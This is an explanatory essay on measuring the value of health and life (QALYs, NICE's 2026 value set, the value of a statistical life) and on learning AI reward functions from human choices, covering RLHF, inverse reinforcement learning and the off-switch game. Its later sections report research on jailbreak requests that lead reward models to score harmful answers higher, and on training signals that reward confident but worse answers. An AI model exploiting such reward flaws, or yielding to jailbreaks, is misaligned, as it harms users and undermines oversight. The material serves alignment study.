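The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not justify this multiplication, because the interviewer asked only about lives of ten years. We also have to assume that a year in pain is equally bad however long the pain lasts, and that each further year of life is worth as much as the one before. Under the second assumption, a person would be indifferent between ten healthy years for certain and an even chance of twenty healthy years or immediate death. Many people would refuse that gamble. The first assumption is doubtful too. Matza,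 Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, asked people in the UK to value arthritis over ten years and over the years they still expected to live. The values tended to be lower when people considered the rest of their lives.

### One illness, three values

Interviewers can avoid probabilities by using the *time trade-off*. They ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in pain, and if the respondent answers eight, living in pain has a value of 0.8. With a *rating scale*, the respondent marks a point on a line that runs from death at 0 to perfect health at 1.

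*Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) collects values from 164 articles published between 1966 and 1999. In one study, 60 healthy volunteers valued angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart). In another, 141 patients with unrelated illnesses valued weakness on one side of the body after a stroke.

| | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
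|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate angina | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Severe angina | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Weakness after a stroke | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

In the review, the rating scale usually gave the lowest values and the standard gamble the highest. (The review's text gives the standard-gamble value for moderate angina as 0.93, but its table gives 0.90.) Because a rating requires no sacrifice, a volunteer can rate severe angina at 0.35 without considering whether she would give up two thirds of her remaining life to be rid of it.

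All three methods rank moderate angina above severe angina, but a ranking isn't enough to set a budget. Suppose a treatment costs £120,000 and gives someone ten years in full health instead of ten years with severe angina. It gains 6.5 QALYs by the rating scale, 4.7 by the time trade-off and 2.9 by the standard gamble, so a QALY costs about £18,000, £26,000 or £41,000. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund. A recent update to NICE's methods lets it use a higher threshold than before, between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. The treatment would be below the threshold by the rating scale, borderline by the time trade-off and too expensive by the standard gamble.

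### Bleichrodt's explanation

The health economist Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that the methods give different results because economists interpret the answers using a false theory of how people choose. In *QALYs without bias?* (2019), Lipman, Brouwer and Attema described and tested his explanation, which draws on prospect theory.

Probability weighting affects only the standard gamble, since the time trade-off involves no probabilities. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gains in 1992, a probability of 0.85 has a weight of about 0.65. If the man with back pain weights probabilities like their median student, life with the pain has a value of 0.65 to him, and ten years of it count as 6.5 QALYs. A cure then gains 3.5 QALYs, more than twice as many as before.

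Loss aversion affects both methods. The man probably compares the treatment with his present life, so full health appears to him as a gain and death as a loss. If losses count for more, he demands better odds before he accepts the treatment, and the pain looks milder than it is. In the time trade-off, the years he would have to give up are also a loss, so he gives up fewer of them. To correct the standard gamble for both influences, Lipman and colleagues use the formula

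value of the state = w(p) / (w(p) + λw(1 − p)),

where w is the weight of a probability and λ measures loss aversion. If probabilities have their stated weight and λ is 1, the formula gives p, the usual answer. Suppose instead that λ is 2.25, the 1992 figure, and that we use the same weighting curve for the chance of dying. The 15 percent chance of death then has a weight of 0.23, and the value of the pain falls to 0.65 / (0.65 + 2.25 × 0.23), or about 0.56.

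The time trade-off also has a bias that lowers the value, because people often care less about years in the distant future, and those are the years they give up. Suppose each year counts 5 percent less to the man than the year before. He may readily give up the last two of ten years even if he doesn't find the pain very bad. If he is indifferent between eight healthy years and ten in pain, life with the pain has a value of 0.84, not the 0.8 that the time trade-off gives. This bias partly cancels the effect of loss aversion in the time trade-off, whereas both biases in our standard gamble raise the value. This would explain why the standard gamble gives higher values.

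Lipman and colleagues asked 99 students in Rotterdam to imagine falling ill at 50 and living with the illness until 70. The students valued three health states by both methods. The researchers used separate questions to measure each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and attitude to later years. The two methods gave significantly different values for all three states, but the differences disappeared after the researchers corrected for these factors.

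This supports Bleichrodt's explanation, though two methods can agree and both be wrong. Lipman and colleagues want further tests of the corrected values. Their formulas also assume that people use life with the illness as their reference point, which nobody had checked for the time trade-off.

The correction also doesn't show that the man made a mistake. He may think it reasonable to give extra weight to the possibility of dying, as Buchak's theory would allow. In that case, 0.56 may be the better estimate of how bad the pain is, but it would be wrong to conclude that he should accept a treatment with a 60 percent chance of success, which he has already told the interviewer he would refuse.

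### The value set that NICE uses in 2026

NICE takes its values from time trade-off interviews with the public. Patients in clinical trials fill in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, about their mobility, ability to wash and dress, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Each area has five answers, from no problems to extreme problems, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A *value set* assigns a number to each state.

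The current UK set, reported in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), is based on interviews with 1,200 adults about 102 of these states and a statistical model that estimates values for the rest. Participants could flag answers they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those answers.

The worst state has a value of −0.567, which means that the public considers it worse than being dead. Even zero healthy years would be better than living in such a state, so interviewers instead ask how many healthy years would be as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the bad state. If a participant answers five, the ten bad years cancel out five healthy ones, and the state has a value of −0.5.

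NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it was adopting this value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the trade association of Britain's drug companies. The old set came from interviews in 1993 and was for a version of the questionnaire with three answers per area. The new set gives most health states higher values, especially the severe ones. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) estimated how the new set would have changed 39 of NICE's past decisions.

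| | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatments (17 decisions) | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other treatments that do not extend life (11 decisions) | −37.5% | +61.4% |

Results for the remaining 11 treatments, which extend life in illnesses other than cancer, were mixed. To see why, suppose the value of an untreated illness rises from 0.4 to 0.55, while its value under treatment rises only from 0.8 to 0.82. Relieving the illness for a year then gains 0.27 QALYs instead of 0.4. But a drug that gives someone two more years with the untreated illness gains 1.1 QALYs instead of 0.8.

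NICE explains in *The EQ-5D-5L* that people are now less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health. It adds that the questionnaire, the interviews and the statistics have changed too, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a change in what people want. Biz and colleagues also found that the two value sets rank some pairs of similar health states in opposite order.

Bleichrodt's account also applies to the new values, because they come from the time trade-off. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, describe a suspicion among researchers that such values are too high overall. If so, NICE undervalues treatments that relieve suffering without extending life. Before the change, NICE acknowledged that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off, and promised to use the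 flexibility in its existing methods to protect them.

### Asking patients or asking the public

People who live with a condition usually value it more highly than people who imagine it. In the studies that Morimoto and Fukui reviewed, breast cancer patients gave the illness the highest values and healthy medical staff gave it the lowest. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients rated their own current health about as highly as a description of life free of the disease.

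The gap between patients' and healthy volunteers' values varies with the condition and the method. For life after a kidney transplant, patients in the review gave an average time trade-off value of 0.72, and healthy volunteers gave 0.59. With the standard gamble, patients gave 0.57 and volunteers 0.80. This reversal may be an accident, because the last average comes from only 11 volunteers and the figures come from different studies.

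Several things could explain why patients give higher values. A healthy person may think about the shock of losing a kidney and forget that daily life goes on afterwards. Patients may have found new pleasures or lowered their expectations. They also judge changes from a different starting point, since for them the illness is normal life and a cure is a gain. The sickest patients may be missing from the data, because people in acute distress can hardly answer such questions.

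The case for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like. A member of the public who would give up three years of life to avoid a colostomy may be acting on fear or disgust that would fade within months, and it seems wrong to spend a health budget on a mistake. An argument for using the public's values instead is that everyone pays for the health service and anyone may need it. Like people buying insurance, taxpayers decide which misfortunes they most want protection from before they know which will happen to them. A patient who has learned to manage with little may also rate life with a condition highly even though society has good reason to prevent it.

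Patients do not always benefit when policy uses their values. On the time trade-off figures for a kidney transplant, restoring someone with a transplant to full health for a year gains 0.41 QALYs by the volunteers' values but only 0.28 by the patients'. Keeping someone with a transplant alive for another year gains 0.59 by the volunteers' values and 0.72 by the patients'. Patients' values therefore give more weight than public values to treatments that extend life with the condition, and less to treatments that cure it.

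Some researchers build *experience-based value sets*, for which people value only their own current health. Kristina Burström and colleagues produced one for Sweden in 2014 from the answers of more than 45,000 people. Sweden's agency for drug subsidies prefers values from people who have the condition in question. Very few people in these surveys are in the most severe health states, so the values for those states are based on few answers.

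People who have lived with an illness may also have to imagine part of the comparison. In a time trade-off, a woman who has been in pain since childhood has to compare years like her own with years in full health, which she may never have had. A healthy volunteer has to imagine the pain instead. Someone who has recently recovered or fallen ill has experienced both, but has to rely on memory for one of them.

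### The value of a statistical life

Wage data come from people with real money and real risks at stake. Suppose two jobs differ only in that one pays an extra $1,000 a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year. If 10,000 workers take the riskier job, we expect one more of them to die each year, and together they receive an extra $10 million. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. It measures how much money workers accept in exchange for small risks, and doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for $10 million.

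We can derive the same figure from expected utility. A worker is just willing to take the riskier job if the extra pay adds as much utility as the extra risk takes away. For small changes this means that

extra pay ÷ extra risk = (utility of living − utility of dying) ÷ utility of one more dollar.

The left side is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million. The right side rises with income because a rich worker gets less utility from another dollar, so she needs more dollars to accept the same risk, even if her life is no better than a poor worker's.

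Real jobs differ in more than risk and pay, so economists collect wages and death rates for many occupations and estimate how pay varies with risk among workers who are similar in other ways, such as education and experience. In a 2003 review, W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found American estimates of the value of a statistical life ranging from under $1 million to more than $20 million in 2000 dollars, with a median of about $7 million. With a range this wide, whether a safety rule's benefits appear to exceed its costs can depend on which study an agency uses.

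### What a wage leaves out

The calculation uses official death rates, but workers act on the risks they believe they face. If the workers in our example think the extra risk is 1 in 20,000, they are accepting $20 million per expected death. If they think it is 1 in 5,000, the figure is $5 million. Workers may also know the true risk but give it too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives a 1 in 10,000 chance a weight of 0.0036, which would reduce the $10 million to less than $300,000. They fitted the curve to probabilities of 1 percent or more, so it isn't a reliable correction here, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the way people weigh very small risks.

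People who take dangerous jobs are also unusual. Suppose half of all workers would accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $500 and the other half only for $3,000. Employers can fill every dangerous job from the first half, so the wage data imply a value of $5 million per life, while the average for all workers is $17.5 million. A government that used the lower figure to design roads would be applying the preferences of roofers and loggers to all drivers. Some workers may instead choose dangerous jobs because they are good at avoiding accidents. Their true risk is then lower than the official rate, so they are paid more per unit of risk than economists estimate.

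Finally, a wage reveals a preference only if the worker had an alternative. In a town with one employer, a man may take a dangerous job for no extra pay because he would otherwise have no income. His choice does not show that he puts no value on his life. Low pay and high risk often go together, and it is difficult to tell from the data whether such workers care less about safety or could not get a better job.

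### One figure for every life

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare the cost of safety rules with the deaths they prevent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. At that value, crash barriers that cost $50 million and should prevent four deaths have a benefit of $56.8 million, which exceeds their cost. At $7 million per death prevented, the benefit would be only $28 million, and the barriers would not be justified.

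The U.S. Department of Transportation bases its current value of a statistical life on a 2013 review of the research, which settled on $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. Since then it has adjusted that number only for inflation and income growth, not for new evidence about what people want. In its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, the department chose to raise the value by 10 percent whenever real incomes rise by 10 percent, though Viscusi and Aldy had estimated a rise of only 5 or 6 percent. Other parts of the government also use the department's figure. Houser and Sunstein (2024), in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, confirmed that the Department of Homeland Security was using it when it was $12.5 million in 2022 dollars.

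Although willingness to pay for safety rises with income, the department uses the same figure for everyone. This departs from individual preferences, but following them would mean spending more to protect some people because they have more money.

In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods and toys, set the value of a statistical life for people under 18 at twice the adult value, or up to about $26 million according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. It withdrew the policy on 24 February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. The notice of withdrawal in the Federal Register (2026) cites Viscusi, who had objected in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. Wage data can't settle whether the value should be higher for children, because young children have no wages. Adults decide how much to spend on car seats and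 bicycle helmets, so even good data on those purchases would measure the parents' preferences about the child's future.

### Beliefs and tastes in insurance

Insurance companies know how often their customers make claims, so their records let economists compare choices with fairly accurate probabilities. The *deductible* is the part of a loss that the customer pays. Suppose a driver pays an extra $60 a year to lower his deductible from $1,000 to $500, and drivers like him have a 5 percent chance of making a claim each year. The lower deductible saves him only $25 a year on average.

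He may believe that his chance of an accident is 13 percent, in which case he expects to save $65. Or he may know that it is 5 percent but give it a weight of 0.13, as Tversky and Kahneman's median student would. He multiplies $500 by 0.13 in both cases, so he buys the same policy. He may also be so averse to risk that he would pay $60 even with correct beliefs and no probability weighting.

Levon Barseghyan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), using the deductibles that American households chose when insuring their cars and homes. They found that a curved utility function alone could not account for the choices. Households behaved as if small chances of a claim were considerably larger than they were. But the researchers could not tell whether the households had overestimated the chances or had judged them correctly but given them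 extra weight.

An insurer who only wants to predict sales does not need to know why a driver chooses the more expensive policy, but a friend who wants to help him does. If he has overestimated his chance of an accident, she should tell him the true figure, and he will probably choose the cheaper policy. If he knows the figure and wants the protection anyway, she has no false belief to correct.

### Surveys against markets

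Surveys and wage data both show that most people will trade some safety for other goods. Survey volunteers would accept a chance of death to be rid of angina, and workers accept a chance of death for higher pay. This fits the continuity axiom and counts against the claim that life is infinitely valuable.

The two sources are hard to combine into a single scale. If we multiply the man's 15 percent risk of death by $10 million, his cure should be worth $1.5 million to him, which is probably more than he owns. The $10 million figure came from people who traded a tiny risk for a small part of their income. As someone spends more, each remaining dollar matters more to them, so we can't use that rate for a risk more than a thousand times as large.

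The official figures also differ greatly. If someone dies with forty healthy years ahead of her, the American figure of $14.2 million amounts to $355,000 for each year lost, many times NICE's upper limit of £35,000 per QALY. The gap partly reflects a difference of purpose and doesn't show that Americans value life more than the English do. The American figure estimates what people would pay for their own safety, while NICE has to consider what else a limited health budget could buy.

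Each method also lacks information that the other provides. In a standard gamble, the interviewer states the odds, but the respondent's choice is hypothetical. Workers face real danger, but the economist doesn't know what odds they had in mind when they took the job. Asking workers how dangerous they think their jobs are would provide some of this information, though a roofer who gives the right death rate may still have little idea what it would be like to survive a fall and live with the injury.

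## How AI systems turn human choices into a reward function

AI developers use numbers inferred from human choices more directly than health officials use the cost per QALY. Officials can consider that figure and still decide against it, whereas developers train a system to obtain the highest number it can. In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, observes the result and receives a numerical score, or *reward*, at each step. A *reward function* determines the scores, and the system gradually learns to act in ways that produce a high total score. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of these rewards, an idea called the *reward hypothesis*.

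The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns utilities only to complete futures, so it doesn't establish this hypothesis. As Russell pointed out, expressing those utilities as sums of rewards also requires an assumption about time.

### From whole futures to single steps

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what that assumption has to be. The vNM axioms alone are enough if the reward for each step is the change it makes to the utility of everything so far. If passing an exam raises the utility of the nurse's history from 5 to 7, that step earns 2, and the rewards always add up to the utility of the whole history. But to calculate such a reward, a system may have to remember everything that has happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

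For Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Take any two futures and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires this to multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the step but not on the futures. A ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

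for every step t and every continuation h.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the nurse has a good year or a bad one, and in one of the two cases she must do a month of paperwork first. If γ is 1, she doesn't care which year the paperwork delays. If she is impatient and would rather delay the bad year, γ is below 1.

Keeping a promise violates the axiom. The nurse would rather visit her father on Sunday than go to a concert if she has promised to visit him, but would rather go to the concert if she hasn't. The visit would therefore need a higher reward than the concert in the first case and a lower one in the second. The factor γ can shrink the difference between the visit and the concert but can't reverse it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give promises and the value of a coherent life story as examples of what Markov rewards miss.

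We can repair this by describing the second step more fully, as "visiting her father as promised" or "breaking a promise to hear a concert". We used the same method for the disappointment of the nurse's colleague. It requires the designer to know in advance which parts of the past matter, because no reward function can teach the system to keep a promise it has no record of.

### Goals that no single reward fits

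In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied goals defined as sets of acceptable behaviors. In one example, a system moving around a grid should always go in the same direction, but it can pick any direction. No Markov reward makes these behaviors better than all others.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose a hospital robot meets two people in a corridor, one after the other. It should pass both on the left or both on the right. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for passing the first person on the left or right, and l₂ and r₂ the rewards for the second. Both acceptable patterns must earn the highest total, T, so

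l₁ + l₂ = T and r₁ + r₂ = T.

The two unacceptable patterns earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. These also add up to 2T, so at least one earns T or more. Any reward that makes both acceptable patterns best therefore makes an unacceptable one just as good.

Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random goals for small environments and, under nearly all the conditions they tried, found some that no Markov reward could represent. They also provide an efficient procedure for finding a suitable reward function or determining that none exists. Even when a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the system will operate.

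Bowling and colleagues reply that the goals in this group violate their fifth axiom and that a record of the earlier step solves the problem, as it does for the promise. Another of Abel's examples ranks two behaviours that differ only in a situation the system never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal, because both behaviours lead to the same history.

Goals that limit an average are harder to fit with a reward function. For example, a taxi firm might want the highest average profit from plans that use at most 10 units of energy on average.

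| | Energy | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | £3 |
| Plan B | 12 | £5 |
| Plan C | 8 | £0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 9 | £1.50 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 10 | £2.50 |

The firm prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. But it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, which violates independence. More detailed rewards can't help, because no vNM utility function represents the firm's ranking.

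Some researchers therefore use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of acceptable behaviours, some list of rewards picks out that set, provided the behaviours involve no randomness. For the robot in the corridor, one reward could give +1 for passing the first person on the left and −1 for passing the second on the left, and another could give the opposite. Requiring both totals to be at least zero then allows only the two acceptable patterns. But if only the average totals must be at least zero, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two unacceptable patterns also qualifies.

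Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's lists of numbers, in which safety comes before everything else, to sequences of steps. In their example, the system gives up a large reward to take a safer path, but pursues the reward when both paths are equally dangerous.

Absolute priority suits a rule that almost never conflicts with other goals. A taxi programmed to put avoiding passengers' deaths above every other goal would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. The people in the standard gambles and the wage data accepted some risk of death in exchange for other benefits, so a system that refused all such trade-offs would not be following their preferences.

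A list of rewards still gives a complete ranking if the system compares the numbers in order. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that a person cannot compare. The student who cannot compare medicine and music therefore has no reward function of this kind, however carefully we describe the steps.

### Inferring what someone wants from what she does

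Few people could write down a reward function for their own lives, so researchers try to infer one from behaviour. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*. The simplest version assumes that a person always does what is best for her. The more common version allows for random errors with the formula

P(c) ∝ exp(βE[U(c)]).

The probability that she chooses c rises with its expected utility, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she makes fewer mistakes.

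Suppose a woman drives home along the coast on 73 days out of 100 and takes the motorway on the other 27. The ratio is about 2.7, or e¹, so β times the difference in utility between the routes is about 1. The difference could be 1 with a β of 1, or 0.5 with a β of 2, and we can't tell which from her choices alone. This doesn't matter if β is the same for all her choices, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. But she may choose a route absent-mindedly and a car carefully. A machine that assumed the same β for both would wrongly infer a stronger preference from her care over the car.

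The formula also uses her expected utility, so inferring her preferences requires knowing what she believes. If she takes the coast road because her map wrongly shows roadworks on the motorway, the machine may infer that she loves the sea. The formula allows for occasional slips, but it treats a mistake she repeats every day as a strong preference.

Watching a person for longer doesn't solve the problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which captures what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns that into behaviour. Different combinations of the two can predict exactly the same moves by, for example, a chess beginner who keeps losing his queen.

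- He wants to win and makes a beginner's mistakes.
- He wants to lose, and his planner works towards the opposite of whatever he wants, again with a beginner's mistakes.
- He wants nothing and moves by fixed habit.
- He wants to make precisely the moves he makes, and he succeeds every time.

The descriptions agree on every move he would make in every position, so watching more games can't show which one is right. Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data, and Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that would help here. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second description is about as short as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. The last two need little more than a list of what he does in each position. The first probably takes a longer program than those two, because it has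 to specify which mistakes he makes and how often.

"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" describes a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into choices. The paper proves that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing the signs of both barely changes the length of the description. It also conjectures, with supporting examples, that the sensible description is longer than others that fit the same choices. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed the prices people offered for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planner would have to include many such details.

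Asking the beginner what he wants doesn't avoid the result, because his answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it we have to assume that he is trying to answer truthfully. People interpret each other's mistakes and often agree about them, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and want researchers to build a few of them into machines.

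Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A machine that assumed this would treat a decision made after long thought as better evidence of what someone wants than a hurried one. It would also reject the theory that the beginner is skilfully losing on purpose, because that theory doesn't explain why he improves when he has more time. But the assumption may be wrong about a particular person, and the machine can't prove it from her behaviour.

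### Why an uncertain machine has a reason to ask

Russell's proposal reduces the danger of a wrong guess about a person's preferences. A machine that treats its estimate as uncertain can often serve her better by checking with her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) develops the argument.

The assistant has found a cheap flight that the user can't cancel. It estimates a 60 percent chance that booking the flight would raise her utility by 10 units and a 40 percent chance that it would lower her utility by 10.

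| | Expected utility for the user |
|---|---|
| Book now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask, and book only if she agrees | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Asking is best, even if the interruption lowers her utility by 1 unit. The same calculation gives the assistant a reason to let her switch it off. If she reaches for the switch as it starts to book, she probably doesn't want the flight, so stopping has a higher expected utility than continuing. An assistant that was certain she wanted the flight would learn nothing from her reaction and would have no such reason to stop.

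The assistant has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it estimates a 99 percent chance that she wants the flight, booking now is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9 minus the penalty of 1, so it books without asking. This is reasonable if the estimate is good. But if the assistant left out some possibility at the start, such as a wish to stop flying altogether, more data may only make it more confident in a mistake.

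It also matters how reliable the assistant thinks she is. Suppose it goes back to its first estimate but believes that she answers such questions correctly only 65 percent of the time. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 0.65 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 1.5,

which is less than the 2 it expects from booking now. Deciding when to defer to her therefore requires an assumption about her mistakes, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't provide. Still, uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to collect more evidence before it does something irreversible, and a system that maximises a fixed reward function has no such reason.

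### From comparisons to scores

Developers can train a chatbot on human choices through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which OpenAI used in 2022 to train a language model to follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second AI model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores predict which one people prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

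The scores come from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the noisy-choice formula for two options:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))).

Suppose raters pick answer A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters pick the first over the second. For 73 percent this is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so we can give A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0. The formula then predicts that raters will pick A over C 88 percent of the time.

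Training on the average score treats B as being as good as a coin toss between A and C, since both average 1, although no rater considered a gamble. Suppose the question is about a medicine, and A gives a specific and correct dose, B advises the user to check with a pharmacist, and C gives a wrong dose. A rater who dreads C might consider a gamble between A and C as good as B only if it offered a 90 percent chance of A. Her vNM utility for B would then be 0.9 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, whereas B's average score rescaled to the same range is 0.5.

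Suppose a more confident style of writing would turn 60 percent of the chatbot's B answers into A answers and the other 40 percent into C answers. The average score would rise from 1 to 1.2, so training would favour the new style, even though the rater's expected utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

The scores measure how consistently raters pick one answer over another, which may differ from how much better it is. If 99 percent of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the difference in score is about 4.6. If 60 percent prefer the better of two pieces of advice about a serious illness, the difference is only 0.4. The scores would also measure importance if people always made fewer mistakes when more was at stake, but medical advice is harder to judge than spelling.

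For some uses, the scale doesn't matter. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers only has to rank them correctly. They propose simpler training methods that aim only at the ranking. A chatbot that writes ten answers and sends the one with the highest score would make the same choice if we squared all its positive scores. The medicine example needs more than a ranking, because a change of style improves some answers and worsens others.

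Some newer training methods partly discard the scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in 2025, by generating a group of answers to each question, subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the spread. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then have the same effect as scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. This prevents questions with widely spread scores from dominating the training, but it also removes any information about which questions matter most. Rescaling doesn't correct the attitude to risk, because the middle score is still halfway between the other two. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, but in mathematics and programming it rewarded correct answers using automatic checks, which don't require human comparisons.

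Developers could measure raters' attitudes to risk by asking whether they would rather have answer B for certain or an 80 percent chance of answer A and a 20 percent chance of answer C. This would be a standard gamble with chatbot answers in place of health states, and probability weighting and loss aversion would also distort the resulting utilities.

### Raters who want different things

So far we have treated the raters as one person who sometimes makes mistakes. In practice, a 73 to 27 percent split may come from raters who consistently disagree with each other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when something the reward model can't observe, such as a rater's income, influences the comparisons.

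In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of students are wealthy, and that including the information lowers each wealthy student's utility by 1 unit and raises each poor student's by 10. Including it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80 percent of comparisons favor answers without it, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

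Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward scores follow the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The result can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to either alternative, but B ranks first because its average share of wins is 70%, compared with 60% for A.

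| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. Without answer C, A would have scored higher than B. The majority could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40 percent and raise C's to 50 percent.

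We can't tell from these rankings whether A or B would give the raters more utility on average. B would give more if the majority only slightly preferred A and the minority hated A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from such comparisons, however many comparisons it uses. The ranking is correct if raters' differences and errors affect every answer in the same way, but that isn't true for the Pell Grant, which matters far more to some students than to others.

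They also tested a reward model that learns a range of possible scores for each answer. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They then counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

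| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, low end used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom of its range; learning a range did not help by itself. Using the bottom of the range penalises answers that score well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness. This makes the system risk-averse, but the designers chose how risk-averse. The raters never indicated how much helpfulness they would give up to avoid a harmful answer.

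Later research supports the view that disagreement among raters is more than noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced most of the disagreements they studied to unclear requests and differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be. They also found that standard reward models failed to distinguish answers that raters disagreed on from answers they agreed on.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much such differences could reduce users' average utility. They assumed that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, and compared the average utility that a trained chatbot provides with the best average possible. In the worst case, the best possible average exceeds what standard training achieves by a factor that grows with the users' consistency. A user who almost always picks his favourite does so whether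 he prefers it slightly or strongly, so his choices give less information about how much he cares. An alternative method trains a chatbot to win at least half of all comparisons against any rival. Its worst-case factor is about half as large when there is no penalty for drifting from the original model. Adding that penalty can make the factor for standard training far larger.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and ordinary users may lose much less. But a developer who wants to serve users equally well on average needs to know how strongly each user prefers one answer to another. As with Harsanyi's theorem, putting those strengths on a common scale requires a judgement that can't be derived from any set of individual choices.

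### Training with prospect theory

*KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) bases a training method on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. The method uses single answers that people have marked as good or bad, which are easier to collect than comparisons. It assigns each answer a reward that measures how much more likely the chatbot has become to produce it since training began. It then compares this reward with a reference point, the average change across answers, and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve. As in prospect theory, each additional gain or loss matters less, and developers can give bad answers more weight than good ones.

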